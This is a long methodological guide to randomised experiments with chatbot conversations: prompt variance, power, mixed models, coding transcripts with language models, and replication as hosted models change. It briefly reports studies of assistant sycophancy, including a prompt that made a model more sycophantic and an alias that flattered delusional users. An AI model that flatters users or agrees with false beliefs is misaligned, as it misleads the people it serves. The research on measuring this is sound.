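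This gives 3.10 with one prompt per arm and 1.55 with ten. The number of respondents is 500 per arm throughout the table.

| Prompts per arm | Respondents per prompt | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3.10 | Unknown |
| 2 | 250 | 2.37 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.79 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.55 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 25 | 1.41 | 2.9 |

The margin in the first row is unknown because a study with one prompt per arm provides no information about how much prompts vary. The 3.10 depends entirely on the assumed 2 points, and the study's own software would report 1.26. Two prompts per arm give only a very rough estimate of the variation, so the margin is enormous. If the true difference is about 4 points, the study needs about ten prompts per arm before the interval is likely to exclude zero.

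Adding respondents does not make up for having too few prompts. With one prompt per arm, the standard error would still be 2.84 with ten thousand respondents per arm. When the number of stimuli is fixed, statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, often levels off well below 100% as participants are added, though Judd and colleagues find that many researchers expect enough participants to guarantee it. With five prompts per arm and a true difference of 4 points, power would never rise much above 80%.

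If correcting assistants in general lower confidence by 4 points, about 8% of randomly chosen pairs of prompts would still show a difference in the opposite direction. If the true difference is 2 points, 24% would. Wells and Windschitl call this "diametrical error" and point out that adding participants makes it more likely, because the reversed difference is then more likely to be statistically significant.

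Writing the prompts in pairs helps. The researcher writes ten base prompts that differ in role, tone and detail, and makes an agreeable and a correcting version of each by changing one instruction. Whatever the base prompt does to both versions then cancels out. If 3 of the 4 units of prompt variance come from the base, the standard error falls from 1.55 to

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{400}{500} + \frac{1}{10}\right)} \approx 1.34$$

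Judd and colleagues recommend such "crossed" designs wherever the stimuli allow it.

The prompts don't have to be a random sample from a list of all prompts, since no such list exists. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that treating stimuli as random only reflects the fact that the researcher could have chosen others. But ten paraphrases of one prompt by the same model will probably resemble each other more than prompts by ten researchers would, in which case the standard error will be too small for a general claim. It is better, though less tidy, to ask several colleagues to each write a prompt from a one-line definition of the construct.

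### When one product is enough

None of this applies to a company that wants to know how its own assistant affects people. It has one model and one system prompt, and its users will never encounter the other nine. Wolsiefer, writing about implicit measures in psychology, explains that results from a fixed set of stimuli can generalise to new participants as long as the stimuli are exactly the same, as they are for the company. If the company compares its current prompt with one proposed replacement, 1.26 is the right standard error for the difference between them.

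That figure applies only to a claim about those two prompts with that model, for people like the respondents, on the question they discussed. A title such as "Agreeable AI makes people overconfident" makes a much broader claim. The company may also need a broader claim if it rewrites its prompt every few weeks, because a decision to make the assistant "more correcting" from now on would apply to prompts nobody has written yet. In that case, 3.10 is closer to the right figure.

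Even a study of a single product needs several topics if it is to describe what happens when people use the product, because they talk about much more than planets. The question about the hottest planet is the same in both arms, so it cannot be confounded with the treatment in the way a prompt can, but the effect may be specific to that question. People may readily accept that Mercury is not the hottest planet but defend their views on diet at length.

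### How much effects vary in practice

The 2-point figure for prompts is invented, and evidence from human respondents that would replace it is thin. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best guide, since they randomly assigned both models and strategies. In their third study, conversations moved opinions by the following amounts compared with the control group:

| Model | Effect (percentage points) |
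|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 |

These effects have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The study had almost 20,000 participants, so it measured each model's effect quite precisely. But if we treat the four models as a sample of leading models, the sample size is only four, and a rough calculation gives an average effect of 10.0 points for such models, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 12.3.

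To test whether larger models in general persuade better, Hackenburg and colleagues switched the unit of analysis to the model. They estimated an effect for each of 17 models and fitted a line through the estimates. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion. For only the models that their developers had prepared for public use, the estimate was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Those models differed in many ways besides size, and recruiting more participants would not have changed that.

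Effects also varied between the eight strategies. The information prompt was 2.3 points more persuasive than the basic prompt, and the next-best strategy was 1.4 points more persuasive. Moral reframing and deep canvassing (drawing out people's own views before arguing) did worse than the basic prompt. Different wordings of a single strategy would presumably vary less than these strategies did, so a standard deviation of 2 points is probably too high for paraphrases, though it may be about right for prompts that independent researchers would write. Models matter less in some settings, such as the policy discussions that Hewitt and colleagues studied.

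Evidence about paraphrases comes mostly from simulated respondents. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) told ten models to role-play shoppers, such as a 59-year-old professor with a high income. Each simulated shopper read a customer's message about wanting sneakers or boots and said whether they would be interested in buying the product. To see how often standard tests go wrong, Helm and Priebe split their 50 wordings of the sneakers message into two sets and tested one against the other. Any difference the tests found was a false positive, because both sets contained paraphrases of the same message.

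With 50 simulated shoppers, a common test that treats shoppers as independent found a significant difference in 31% to 72% of samples, depending on the model and the number of wordings and repeats. It should have found one in only 5%. The exception was a model that always answered yes and so never produced a difference. The test found too many differences because a wording that appeals to one simulated shopper tends to appeal to the others, the same problem that arises with interviewers.

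Helm and Priebe's alternative works on wordings instead of shoppers. Applied to the running study with ten pairs of prompts, it would go as follows:

1. For each pair, subtract average confidence with the agreeable version from average confidence with the correcting version.
2. Average the ten differences.
3. Flip the signs of some of the ten differences at random and average them again. Repeat this many times.
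4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

If the instruction makes no difference, each pair is as likely to favour one version as the other, so flipping the signs of the differences shows what chance alone would produce. In the test on sneakers, the method found false differences in 2% to 8% of samples with 50 shoppers. Ten pairs allow 1,024 patterns of signs, but five allow only 32. The smallest possible p-value with five pairs is therefore $2/32 = 0.0625$, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

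The test should also work for live chat, since its logic doesn't depend on who answers, but Helm and Priebe's numbers don't apply there. Their simulated shoppers answered every wording up to 20 times, while a person has one chat, and they varied a message that the shopper read, not the instructions to a conversation partner. The direction of the preference also depended on the model, with one eight-billion-parameter model leaning towards sneakers and another of the same size towards boots. This is more of a concern for simulated shoppers than for people, whose preferences do not come from the model.

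### How many respondents

With one conversation each and a claim about two particular assistants, the usual formula applies. To detect a difference of $\delta$ with 80% power at the 5% level, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7 \times 400}{\delta^2}$$

The required sample is 392 people per arm to detect a difference of 4 points, 697 for 3 points and 1,568 for 2 points. With 500 per arm, the running study can reliably detect a difference of about 3.5 points.

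Asking about confidence both before and after the chat is the easiest way to improve precision. If the two ratings correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first removes 36% of the variance in the second, and 251 people per arm are enough to detect a 4-point difference. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for earlier attitudes this way.

More people are needed when the assistants don't always deliver the assigned treatment. Suppose correction lowers confidence by 4 points, but the correcting assistant corrects only 93% of people and the agreeable one corrects 2%. The difference between the arms then shrinks to 3.64 points. Detecting it takes 473 people per arm, 21% more than with perfect delivery.

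The other outcome, whether people revise a wrong answer, can be measured only among those who started out wrong. Detecting a difference between revision rates of 50% and 60% takes about 384 such people per arm. If 60% of respondents get the planet wrong at first, the researcher has to recruit 640 per arm.

### Dividing the budget

For a broader claim, the researcher has to divide the budget among respondents, prompts, topics and models. If both arms use the same topics, models and pairs of prompts, and software assigns each of these at random and independently, the standard error is approximately

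$$\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{\omega_P^2}{P} + \frac{\omega_K^2}{K} + \frac{\omega_M^2}{M}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of respondents, and $P$, $K$ and $M$ are the numbers of prompt pairs, topics and models. Each $\omega^2$ is the variance across pairs, topics or models of the difference between the arms. The table assumes hypothetical standard deviations of 1.4 points across pairs, 2.5 across topics and 1.4 across models, though the value for models matches the spread in the third study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

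| Respondents | Prompt pairs | Topics | Models | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.26 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1.71 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1.46 |

Quadrupling the sample barely reduces the standard error in a study with one prompt pair, one topic and one model. Spreading the original 1,000 people over ten prompt pairs, ten topics and four models halves the standard error without any extra recruitment. There are 800 combinations of arm, pair, topic and model, so most will have only one or two respondents, but the analysis doesn't need to estimate each combination separately.

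As a rule of thumb, Judd and colleagues suggest adding to whichever sample is smallest if the components are similar in size. Going from 10 stimuli to 20 usually increases power more than going from 300 participants to 310. Helm and Priebe reached a similar conclusion about their simulated shoppers. With one of the larger models, they detected the preference for one product in 29% of samples with 5 wordings repeated 20 times each, and in 90% of samples with 20 wordings repeated 5 times each.

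Extra prompts and topics take some work to add. Every prompt needs its own delivery check, although simulated users can do most of the checking. Every topic needs a question with a clear right answer that many people get wrong, and such questions are surprisingly hard to find. Models are the most awkward to add, because they differ in speed and in the settings they accept. For the running study, a reasonable plan is ten prompt pairs, ten factual questions and two or three models, with about 1,000 respondents. If money runs short, the study should first cut down to one model, and the paper should then name that model in its main claim.

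### The matching regression

The analysis has to allow for everything that the claim generalises over. A mixed model does this by combining fixed effects, which the study wants to estimate, with random effects, which describe how prompts, topics and models vary:

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_i + \gamma x_i + (a_p + b_p z_i) + (c_k + d_k z_i) + (e_m + f_m z_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

The variable $z_i$ is 0.5 in the correcting arm and −0.5 in the agreeable one, so $\beta_1$ is the average difference between the arms. Confidence before the chat, minus its mean, is $x_i$. The terms $a_p$, $c_k$ and $e_m$ let confidence be higher or lower overall for a given prompt pair, topic or model, while $b_p$, $d_k$ and $f_m$ let the effect of the arm differ. Everything to do with the individual person and their conversation goes into $\varepsilon_i$. In the statistical language R, with the lme4 package, the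 model is

`lmer(confidence ~ arm + baseline + (arm | pair) + (arm | topic) + (arm | model))`

If the prompts are not in pairs, `(1 | prompt)` replaces `(arm | pair)`, and each of the 20 prompts needs its own label. If respondents have several chats each, the model should also include a term for the respondent.

The term `(1 | topic)` lets topics differ in average confidence but assumes that the arm has the same effect on every topic. Barr and colleagues warn that leaving out the varying effects in such designs can produce "catastrophically high" rates of false positives. A model with all these terms sometimes fails to converge, in which case Judd and colleagues suggest dropping the more complicated terms that are least likely to matter.

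Two or three models are too few to estimate how models vary, so the researcher should treat them as fixed, report the effect for each one, and confine the claim to those models. Having few prompts also makes the usual clustered standard errors unreliable. Didenko and colleagues cite advice that these need about 50 clusters, and put the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. With ten prompt pairs, it is safer to use a small-sample correction such as Satterthwaite's, or simply to run a t-test on the ten differences.

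## Using the transcripts as behavioural data

All the outcomes so far have been answers to survey questions, but the running study also produces 1,000 transcripts. Researchers can treat these as outcomes, by measuring how long people talk, what they disclose, or whether they accept or challenge advice. They can also use them to explain a later outcome, such as whether people who received more corrections changed their minds more. Because people are randomly assigned to arms, a difference in transcripts between arms can be attributed to the treatment, as long as the measure means the same thing in both. Conversations within an arm also differ for reasons that were not randomised, so a link between those differences and a later outcome may not be causal.

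### Comparing behaviour between arms

Transcripts can reveal things that people don't report about themselves. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people comforted a model that played someone in trouble, such as a worker who had lost a job. The researchers randomly assigned participants to no coaching, two short videos, feedback from an AI coach, or both. Another model scored participants' messages on six behaviours that the researchers had chosen in advance. Compared with no coaching, the AI coach led participants to encourage the other person to say more (by 0.59 standard deviations) and to give less unsolicited advice (by 0.57). Participants' ratings of their own empathy were unrelated to how well they expressed it.

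The arms are comparable because the model had the same kind of role in all of them, so everyone had similar opportunities to sympathise or give advice. In the running study, respondents in one arm have far more opportunities to challenge the assistant than those in the other. As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher counts these challenges, and respondents in both arms challenge one in four statements that contradict them. Suppose also that the correcting assistant contradicts each respondent twice on average, and the agreeable one 0.1 times. The transcripts will then contain an average of 0.5 challenges per person in the correcting arm and 0.025 in the agreeable arm, a twentyfold difference even though both groups are equally willing to argue.

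Counting challenges per contradiction creates another problem. The agreeable assistant contradicts few people, and most of them had asked whether it was sure, so they differ from the people in the other arm.

A fixed task after the chat gives a cleaner measure. Once respondents have answered the outcome questions, the assistant could send everyone the same prewritten message claiming that Saturn is the only planet with rings. This is false, since Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune also have rings, and the last page of the survey should say so. Everyone types a reply, and the researcher counts how many challenge the claim. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly used the final decision in each task as their outcome, which let them include people who had no chat and therefore no transcript.

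Length needs similar care. Conlon and Schwardmann required chats to last between 2.5 and 4 minutes and paid a bonus for engaged, on-topic conversation. Those rules suit a study of decisions, but they would hide most of an arm's effect on how long people want to talk. Calculating one figure per respondent is also safer than pooling all the messages, because pooling gives the most weight to people who write a lot, and the arm may affect which people do.

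The assistant's behaviour also depends on what people say to it, so Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy on identical input as well. They used first replies to the 60 standard opening messages they also sent to other models. The table shows how much more likely the model was to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning.

| | Full conversations | Replies to standard openings |
|---|---|---|
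| Baseline prompt | 29 points | 23 points |
| More sycophantic prompt | 59 points | 66 points |
| Difference between prompts | 30 points | 43 points |

The prompts differ more on the standard openings. Participants' messages may have made the two models' replies more alike, or the models may behave differently in later replies.

### Four effects of what happens in a chat

Comparing outcomes between arms gives the effect of assignment or of a policy. Researchers often want to know which part of the conversation caused the effect, so Fresh and Shin define four more effects. As before, $h$ is the conversation so far and $c$ is a whole conversation. The assistant's next message is $a$. A feature $d$ is something measured from the text, such as politeness, and cumulative exposure $e$ is the sum of a feature over all turns.

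| Effect | Definition | Example from the running study |
|---|---|---|
| Message | $\mathbb{E}[Y_i(h,a) - Y_i(h,a')]$ | Explaining why Venus is hot instead of asking a question, after the same exchange |
| Feature | $\mathbb{E}[Y_i(d) - Y_i(d')]$ | A polite conversation instead of a blunt one |
| Cumulative exposure | $\mathbb{E}[Y_i(e) - Y_i(e')]$ | Three corrections instead of one |
| Whole conversation | $\mathbb{E}[Y_i(c) - Y_i(c')]$ | One complete transcript instead of another |

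The message effect is defined with the conversation history held fixed because the same words can mean different things depending on what came before. In Fresh and Shin's example, a chatbot that says it understands someone's concern about democratic institutions sounds sincere after a respectful exchange but patronising after several dismissive replies.

### Why more corrections can seem to backfire

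The number of corrections a person receives in the correcting arm depends partly on how readily they give in, so counting corrections is a poor way to estimate the effect of cumulative exposure. Suppose all 500 people in that arm first answered Mercury. Of these, 300 are open-minded and usually give in after one correction, while 200 are stubborn and usually argue until they have received three. The table shows hypothetical results.

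| Respondents | Got one correction | Of whom revised | Got three corrections | Of whom revised | True effect of three instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | 260 | 70% | 40 | 75% | +5 points |
| Stubborn | 40 | 20% | 160 | 30% | +10 points |
| Everyone | 300 | 63% | 200 | 39% | +7 points |

Extra corrections help both kinds of people, but those who got three revised their answers less often than those who got one, by 24 percentage points, because stubborn people's own behaviour prompted more corrections. In another study the bias could be in the opposite direction, if curious people ask more questions, receive more corrections and are also more willing to revise.

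Adjusting for confidence before the chat would help only as far as confidence captures stubbornness. A stricter approach is to compare people whose conversations were identical up to a certain point. Fresh and Shin argue that even this may not be enough, because traits the text doesn't reveal could affect both the next message and the outcome. This is a serious concern when the partner is human, but less so with a language model, because its replies to identical histories differ only by chance if the log contains everything the software sent to it.

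In practice, almost no two conversations have identical histories. Kumar and colleagues found that 97.5% of the 16,975 messages people wrote were unique. Researchers therefore have to compare similar histories, and a summary such as "has objected twice" leaves out the participant's tone, which the model was also responding to.

### Features come in bundles

Even if a message were chosen at random, researchers could not tell which of its features had an effect. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, although their theories are about features inside the texts, called latent treatments. Citing Fong and Grimmer, it says a feature's effect can still be estimated if anything else in the text that affects readers is unrelated to the features the researcher measured.

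Chats will often fail that condition, because a correction that explains the atmosphere of Venus is also longer and sounds more expert than a bare correction. Researchers can adjust for length and apparent expertise if they measure them, but not for features that nobody thought to measure.

Costello and colleagues used both transcripts and randomised arms in *Just the Facts*. In the transcripts, they found that larger falls in conspiracy belief were associated with factual argument, and not with rapport or storytelling. This alone would be weak evidence that factual argument caused the falls, since people who give the assistant specific claims to rebut may also be easier to persuade. It is more convincing because the effect was much smaller in the arm without facts.

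In their concise arm, the assistant made about a third fewer factual claims than in the standard arm, yet belief in the theory fell at least as much. This result doesn't support the further idea that each additional claim makes people doubt the theory more.

Participants' own explanations are harder to interpret. Costello and colleagues asked people whose belief had fallen what they found persuasive, and everyone else why they were not persuaded. Because the questions differed, people in the first group were bound to mention more good points about the assistant, whatever had changed their minds.

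### Randomising in the middle of the chat

Fresh and Shin suggest moving randomisation closer to the part of the conversation that interests the researcher. The running study could do this at the third turn of the correcting arm:

1. When a respondent's third message arrives, the software checks whether the person is still defending Mercury. If not, the chat continues as usual.
2. If so, the software randomly chooses between two types of reply, an explanation of why Venus is hotter and a question about why the respondent favours Mercury. It records the choice and its probability.
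3. The model receives the conversation so far, along with an instruction to write a reply of that type.
4. The chat then continues under the usual system prompt, and the respondent answers the outcome questions.

Let $Q_i$ be 1 for respondents who reach the random choice. Comparing the two groups estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i(H_i, a) - Y_i(H_i, a') \mid Q_i = 1]$$

where $H_i$ is the respondent's own history. Respondents' traits shaped those histories, but chance decided which type of reply came next. The effect includes everything that follows from the reply, such as a longer argument or an early exit. People who leave after the random choice must therefore stay in the analysis.

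This result applies only to people who still defend Mercury in their third message. If 180 people do, the researcher can't use this design to learn about the other 320 in the arm, most of whom may have given in sooner. The researcher also should not compare the 180 with people who defend Mercury for three messages in the agreeable arm, because different kinds of people persist with each assistant.

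Precision is another limitation. With 90 people per type and about 30% of them revising, the standard error of the difference is 6.8 percentage points, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 19 points or more. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 330 people per type, or more than 1,800 in the correcting arm.

The probability of each type can depend on the history. For example, the software might choose the question 80% of the time after a long message and 20% after a short one. Talkative people would then get more questions, so the analysis has to weight each respondent by one over the probability of the type they received.

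The effect may also depend on what was said earlier in the conversation. Suppose the explanation raises revisions by 15 points among people who have asked for evidence but has no effect among those who have only insisted. Fresh and Shin distinguish these context-specific effects from their average. The average depends on the sample, as a policy effect does. In this example, it is 5 points if a third of the eligible people asked for evidence and 10 points if two thirds did.

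Bundling remains a problem. An explanation also conveys more information than a question, even if the instructions require replies of similar length.

Some studies randomise each participant repeatedly. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), psychotherapy students practised with a simulated client, and after each session the system chose one of four review activities with equal probability. The analysis estimated each activity's immediate effect, averaged over the students' different histories. A chat study could randomise every reply in the same way, but this works best when an outcome is measured right after each one. Asking for a confidence rating after every message would do this, but it would also make the chat feel like a test.

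Researchers who have only ordinary transcripts may be able to recover some of this information by resending a recorded history to the same model snapshot 200 times and counting how often it explains and how often it asks a question. These counts estimate the missing probabilities. If both types of reply are common, chance largely decided which type the respondent saw. This method requires the exact snapshot and settings. For many histories, the model will also give the same type of reply nearly every time.

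Without randomisation, researchers can only adjust for what they observe and test how fragile the result is. *RAW* (2026) estimates the effect of refusals in conversations with deployed models by comparing chats that seemed about equally likely to end in a refusal. It then varies the assumed strength of a hidden influence on refusals to see how much the conclusion depends on assuming no such influence exists.

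### Showing the conversations to new readers

Researchers can also separate a conversation from the person who helped produce it by using a replay design, in which new respondents read recorded conversations assigned at random. A stubborn reader is then as likely as an open-minded one to get a transcript with three corrections.

Suppose the researcher picks 20 transcripts with one correction and 20 with three, and assigns one to each of 1,000 new people who also think the answer is Mercury. Each transcript has 25 readers, so the design effect for shared texts applies. If answers from people who read the same transcript correlate at 0.05 (a hypothetical figure), the design effect is $1 + 24 \times 0.05 = 2.2$. With revision rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two groups rises from 3.2 to 4.7 percentage points.

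Replay does not separate features that occur together in a transcript. The transcripts with three corrections also contain three defences of Mercury, and some readers may find those convincing. The researcher could take some of these longer transcripts and show one group the full version and the other a version that stops after the first correction. Both groups would then read the same opening by the same person. The full version would still include the extra defences, so the comparison would show the effect of continuing the argument, not of the corrections alone.

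The greater loss is that readers take no part in the conversation. They don't put their own reasons into words or commit to an answer, and the assistant addresses somebody else's doubts. Even the single message in *Just the Facts* responded to the participant's own reasons. A replay may therefore have little effect on readers even if the original conversation changed the participant's mind.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) used a related design. Some participants read paragraphs that a person or a bot had written in advance, while others discussed the issues live with a person or a bot on Telegram. Each reader got a different set of five paragraphs, so the result did not depend on one text. But the prepared arguments lacked the questions and objections that a replay of a recorded chat would preserve.

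### Coding a thousand transcripts

All these analyses require judging what counts as a challenge or a correction, and researchers now often use a language model to do this. Conlon and Schwardmann had Claude Sonnet 4 check 10,022 conversations against a list of arguments for each task and rate how agreeable and flattering the assistant was. On a random subset, the model's codes correlated strongly with those of human coders, both across and within treatments.

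The check within treatments matters because a coder can do well overall and still make different mistakes in each arm. Suppose 100 of the 500 people in each arm of the running study (20%) challenge the false claim about Saturn, but those who talked to the correcting assistant tend to do so more indirectly, by asking whether other planets might have rings too. The coder finds 95 of the challenges in the agreeable arm and only 70 in the correcting arm, with no false positives. It classifies 96.5% of respondents correctly, but the estimated rates are 19% in the agreeable arm and 14% in the correcting arm. This false difference of 5 points has a standard error of 2.3 points and would be statistically significant.

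Hullman and colleagues show that a coder's errors can bias the estimated difference between arms even when those errors average zero overall. If the coder scores one arm too high by $\delta/2$ and the other too low by $\delta/2$, the estimated difference is wrong by $\delta$.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a treatment with a true effect of 1.0. A coder with 85% accuracy and purely random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two coders with about 94% accuracy, whose errors were concentrated in one arm or the other, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. They also had eight language models rescore essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme. The estimated effect was 0.44 with human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. The model that agreed best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

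Validation should therefore report the coder's errors separately for each arm. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) is a good example of how to set up the human coding. It drew a random sample of completed chats from each arm and divided them among three clinicians who did not know the study design or which model had produced the chat. In the running study, coders could also read the respondents' replies without the preceding chat, because the chat would give away the arm. The sample should also include unfinished chats if the analysis does.

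### Correcting the coder's mistakes

Hand-coding a random subsample also makes it possible to correct the estimate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning. In a simplified version, let $M_i$ be the model's code for respondent $i$ and $L_i$ the human code. Let $R_i$ be 1 if a person coded that respondent and 0 otherwise, and let $q_i$ be the probability of being chosen for hand-coding. The corrected code is

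$$\tilde{L}_i = M_i + \frac{R_i}{q_i}(L_i - M_i)$$

Suppose people code a random 100 of the 500 respondents in each arm, so that $q_i = 0.2$. Respondents keep the model's code if they are outside this subsample or if the human and the model agree. If a human finds a challenge that the model missed, the corrected code is $0 + (1-0)/0.2 = 5$, because that respondent also stands in for four others whose challenges the model missed and no human checked.

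The correcting arm has 30 missed challenges, so the subsample should contain about 6 of them. The corrected average is $(70 + 6 \times 5)/500 = 20\%$. In the agreeable arm, the subsample should contain about 1 of the 5 missed challenges, which gives $(95 + 5)/500 = 20\%$. The correction removes the false difference between the arms, apart from sampling error.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a simpler alternative, replacing the model's codes with human codes only in the subsample. In this example, the estimates become 19.2% and 15.2%, so 4 of the 5 percentage points of false difference remain. Using the human codes alone would remove the bias but discard most of the data.

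| Method | Expected difference between arms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's codes only | 5 points | 2.3 |
| Human codes for 100 people per arm | 0 points | 5.7 |
| Model's codes with the correction | 0 points | 3.5 |
| Human codes for everyone | 0 points | 2.5 |

The full method replaces $M_i$ with a prediction of the human code, based on the model's code and other information about the text. Egami and colleagues prove that in large samples the estimates and confidence intervals are valid however biased the model's codes are, even if its errors differ by arm. The main requirement is that researchers know each text's probability of being hand-coded and that this probability is never zero. In one of their tests, a model detecting misinformation coded 78% of the texts correctly. The 95% confidence intervals based on its codes alone contained the true share of misinformation less than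 1% of the time, while the corrected intervals, which used 100 human codes, contained it 96% of the time.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends having experts code 5% to 10% of the texts. That may be enough for a very large archive, but 5% of the running study is only 25 people per arm. The corrected difference would then have a standard error of about 5.7 points, no better than hand-coding 100 people per arm without using the model's codes.

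The method by Egami and colleagues is for coded outcomes and does not directly cover codes used as explanatory variables, such as whether the assistant's reply was a correction. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how a common check can miss errors in an explanatory variable. A language model labelled job advertisements as remote or not, and most of those it labelled remote were. But it missed many of the better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap was almost 40% too small. The estimate could be corrected after someone checked random samples from both labelled groups without seeing the labels. For a chat study, this means reading replies that the coder did not label as corrections as well as those it did. Accurate labels would still not solve the problem of stubborn people prompting extra corrections.

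Human codes can also be wrong, particularly for subjective qualities such as politeness. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the correction to cases where ordinary coders label the subsample and an expert rules on a random part of it. The expert can review most cases where two coders disagree, but must also review some where they agree, because both may have made the same mistake. In the paper's tests, the typical error of the estimates was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's rulings alone, as long as the ordinary codes contained useful information.

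## Repeating the study and reporting it when models change

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes between reproducing a result (same data, same analysis), testing its robustness (same data, a different defensible analysis) and replicating it (same question, new data). The first two work as they do for any survey, and another team can recode the running study's transcripts. A replication cannot give new respondents the same 1,000 conversations, because respondents wrote half of every one, so researchers first have to decide what should stay the same.

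### Three ways to replicate

| What the second team does | What stays the same | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the conversational policy with new respondents | Model, prompts, settings and software | Chance, different respondents, or an unnoticed change in the model |
| Shows new respondents the recorded conversations | Every word | Chance or different readers |
| Tests the same idea with a newer model | The theory, and perhaps the prompts | Chance, different respondents, poor delivery by the new model, or an effect that depends on the model |

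The second row assumes that the original study also included a replay, since a replay may have a weaker effect than a live chat. With a newer model, the second team should check delivery rates first. If the new agreeable assistant corrects 40% of people, the two arms differ much less than they did originally, so a smaller effect would be weak evidence against the theory.

A replication can also seem to fail when it hasn't. Suppose the original study found that the correcting assistant lowered confidence by 4 points, and a rerun of the same size finds a drop of 1 point, each with a standard error of 1.26. Only the original result is statistically significant. But the difference between the two estimates is 3 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{1.26^2 + 1.26^2} \approx 1.8$, so chance could plausibly explain it. *Principles and Guidelines* also cites evidence that replications in the social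 and behavioural sciences typically find less than half the original effect. A smaller effect with a new model is therefore weak evidence that the change of model caused the drop.

While the old model is still available, the second team can compare the two models directly by randomly assigning respondents to one or the other. Both groups then come from the same population in the same week. But to detect a 3-point difference between the two models' effects with 80% power, the team needs about 1,400 people in each of the four combinations of model and arm.

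### How an assistant changes under the same name

A model snapshot is a dated, fixed release that researchers can request by its exact name. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to newer versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) showed early on how much versions can differ. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they asked the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June snapshot called nearly all the numbers composite, although half were prime.

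The June snapshot also no longer followed the instruction to reason step by step, and its answers averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in the earlier snapshot. This matters more for a chat study, because its treatment arms consist of instructions to the model. Chen and colleagues compared two separate snapshots, so their results show what an update can do but don't show that a snapshot changed while keeping the same name.

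*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest` twice, two months apart. A second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations, and graders recorded behaviour such as sycophancy and pushback. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. A sycophancy study that used this alias could have given participants quite different treatments at the start and end of data collection.

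To estimate how often such changes happen, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. At that rate, the chance of a change during a two-week study is about 3%. They found none in the 19 OpenAI models they tracked. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and some of the changes may have made no difference to a conversation.

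The provider can also change the system around a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists safety classifiers, hidden system prompts and request routing among the parts that can change while the model's name stays the same. Hosts differ too. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own service does not. If a new filter blocked messages that contain swearing, the arm with the correcting assistant could lose more replies, because people who insist on Mercury may swear more at that assistant.

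Abraham and Bucknall audited nine providers and found that all offer versioned names, but only five document names that refer to a fixed snapshot, and none gives outsiders a way to verify which model is answering. The name alone doesn't always show whether the model is fixed. Anthropic's undated names have referred to fixed snapshots since Claude 4.6, while DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Researchers should check the provider's documentation and save the model name returned with every reply.

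### Retired models

Providers can withdraw a model snapshot even if they never change it. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists dated snapshots due for shutdown on 23 July 2026, including a speech model that was only 16 months old. According to the IT vendor Private DevOps, OpenAI is also retiring the GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025, and requests for it will then return an error. A study can easily take more than 16 months to get from fieldwork to publication, so even its first readers may be unable to rerun it.

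Providers give varying amounts of notice before retiring a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records six months' notice for a group of audio models in July 2026. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a secondary guide, puts the minimum at three months for chat variants and two weeks for previews. Another host may keep a model longer. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. Researchers should look up the retirement date before choosing a model and run any exact replication soon after the original study.

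### Hosted and stored models

| Set-up | Realism | Permanence |
|---|---|---|
| The company's chat app | Exactly what its users get | The company can change it at any time |
| A commercial model accessed from the survey software | A model people use, without the app's own instructions and filters | It lasts until retirement, and the layers around it may change |
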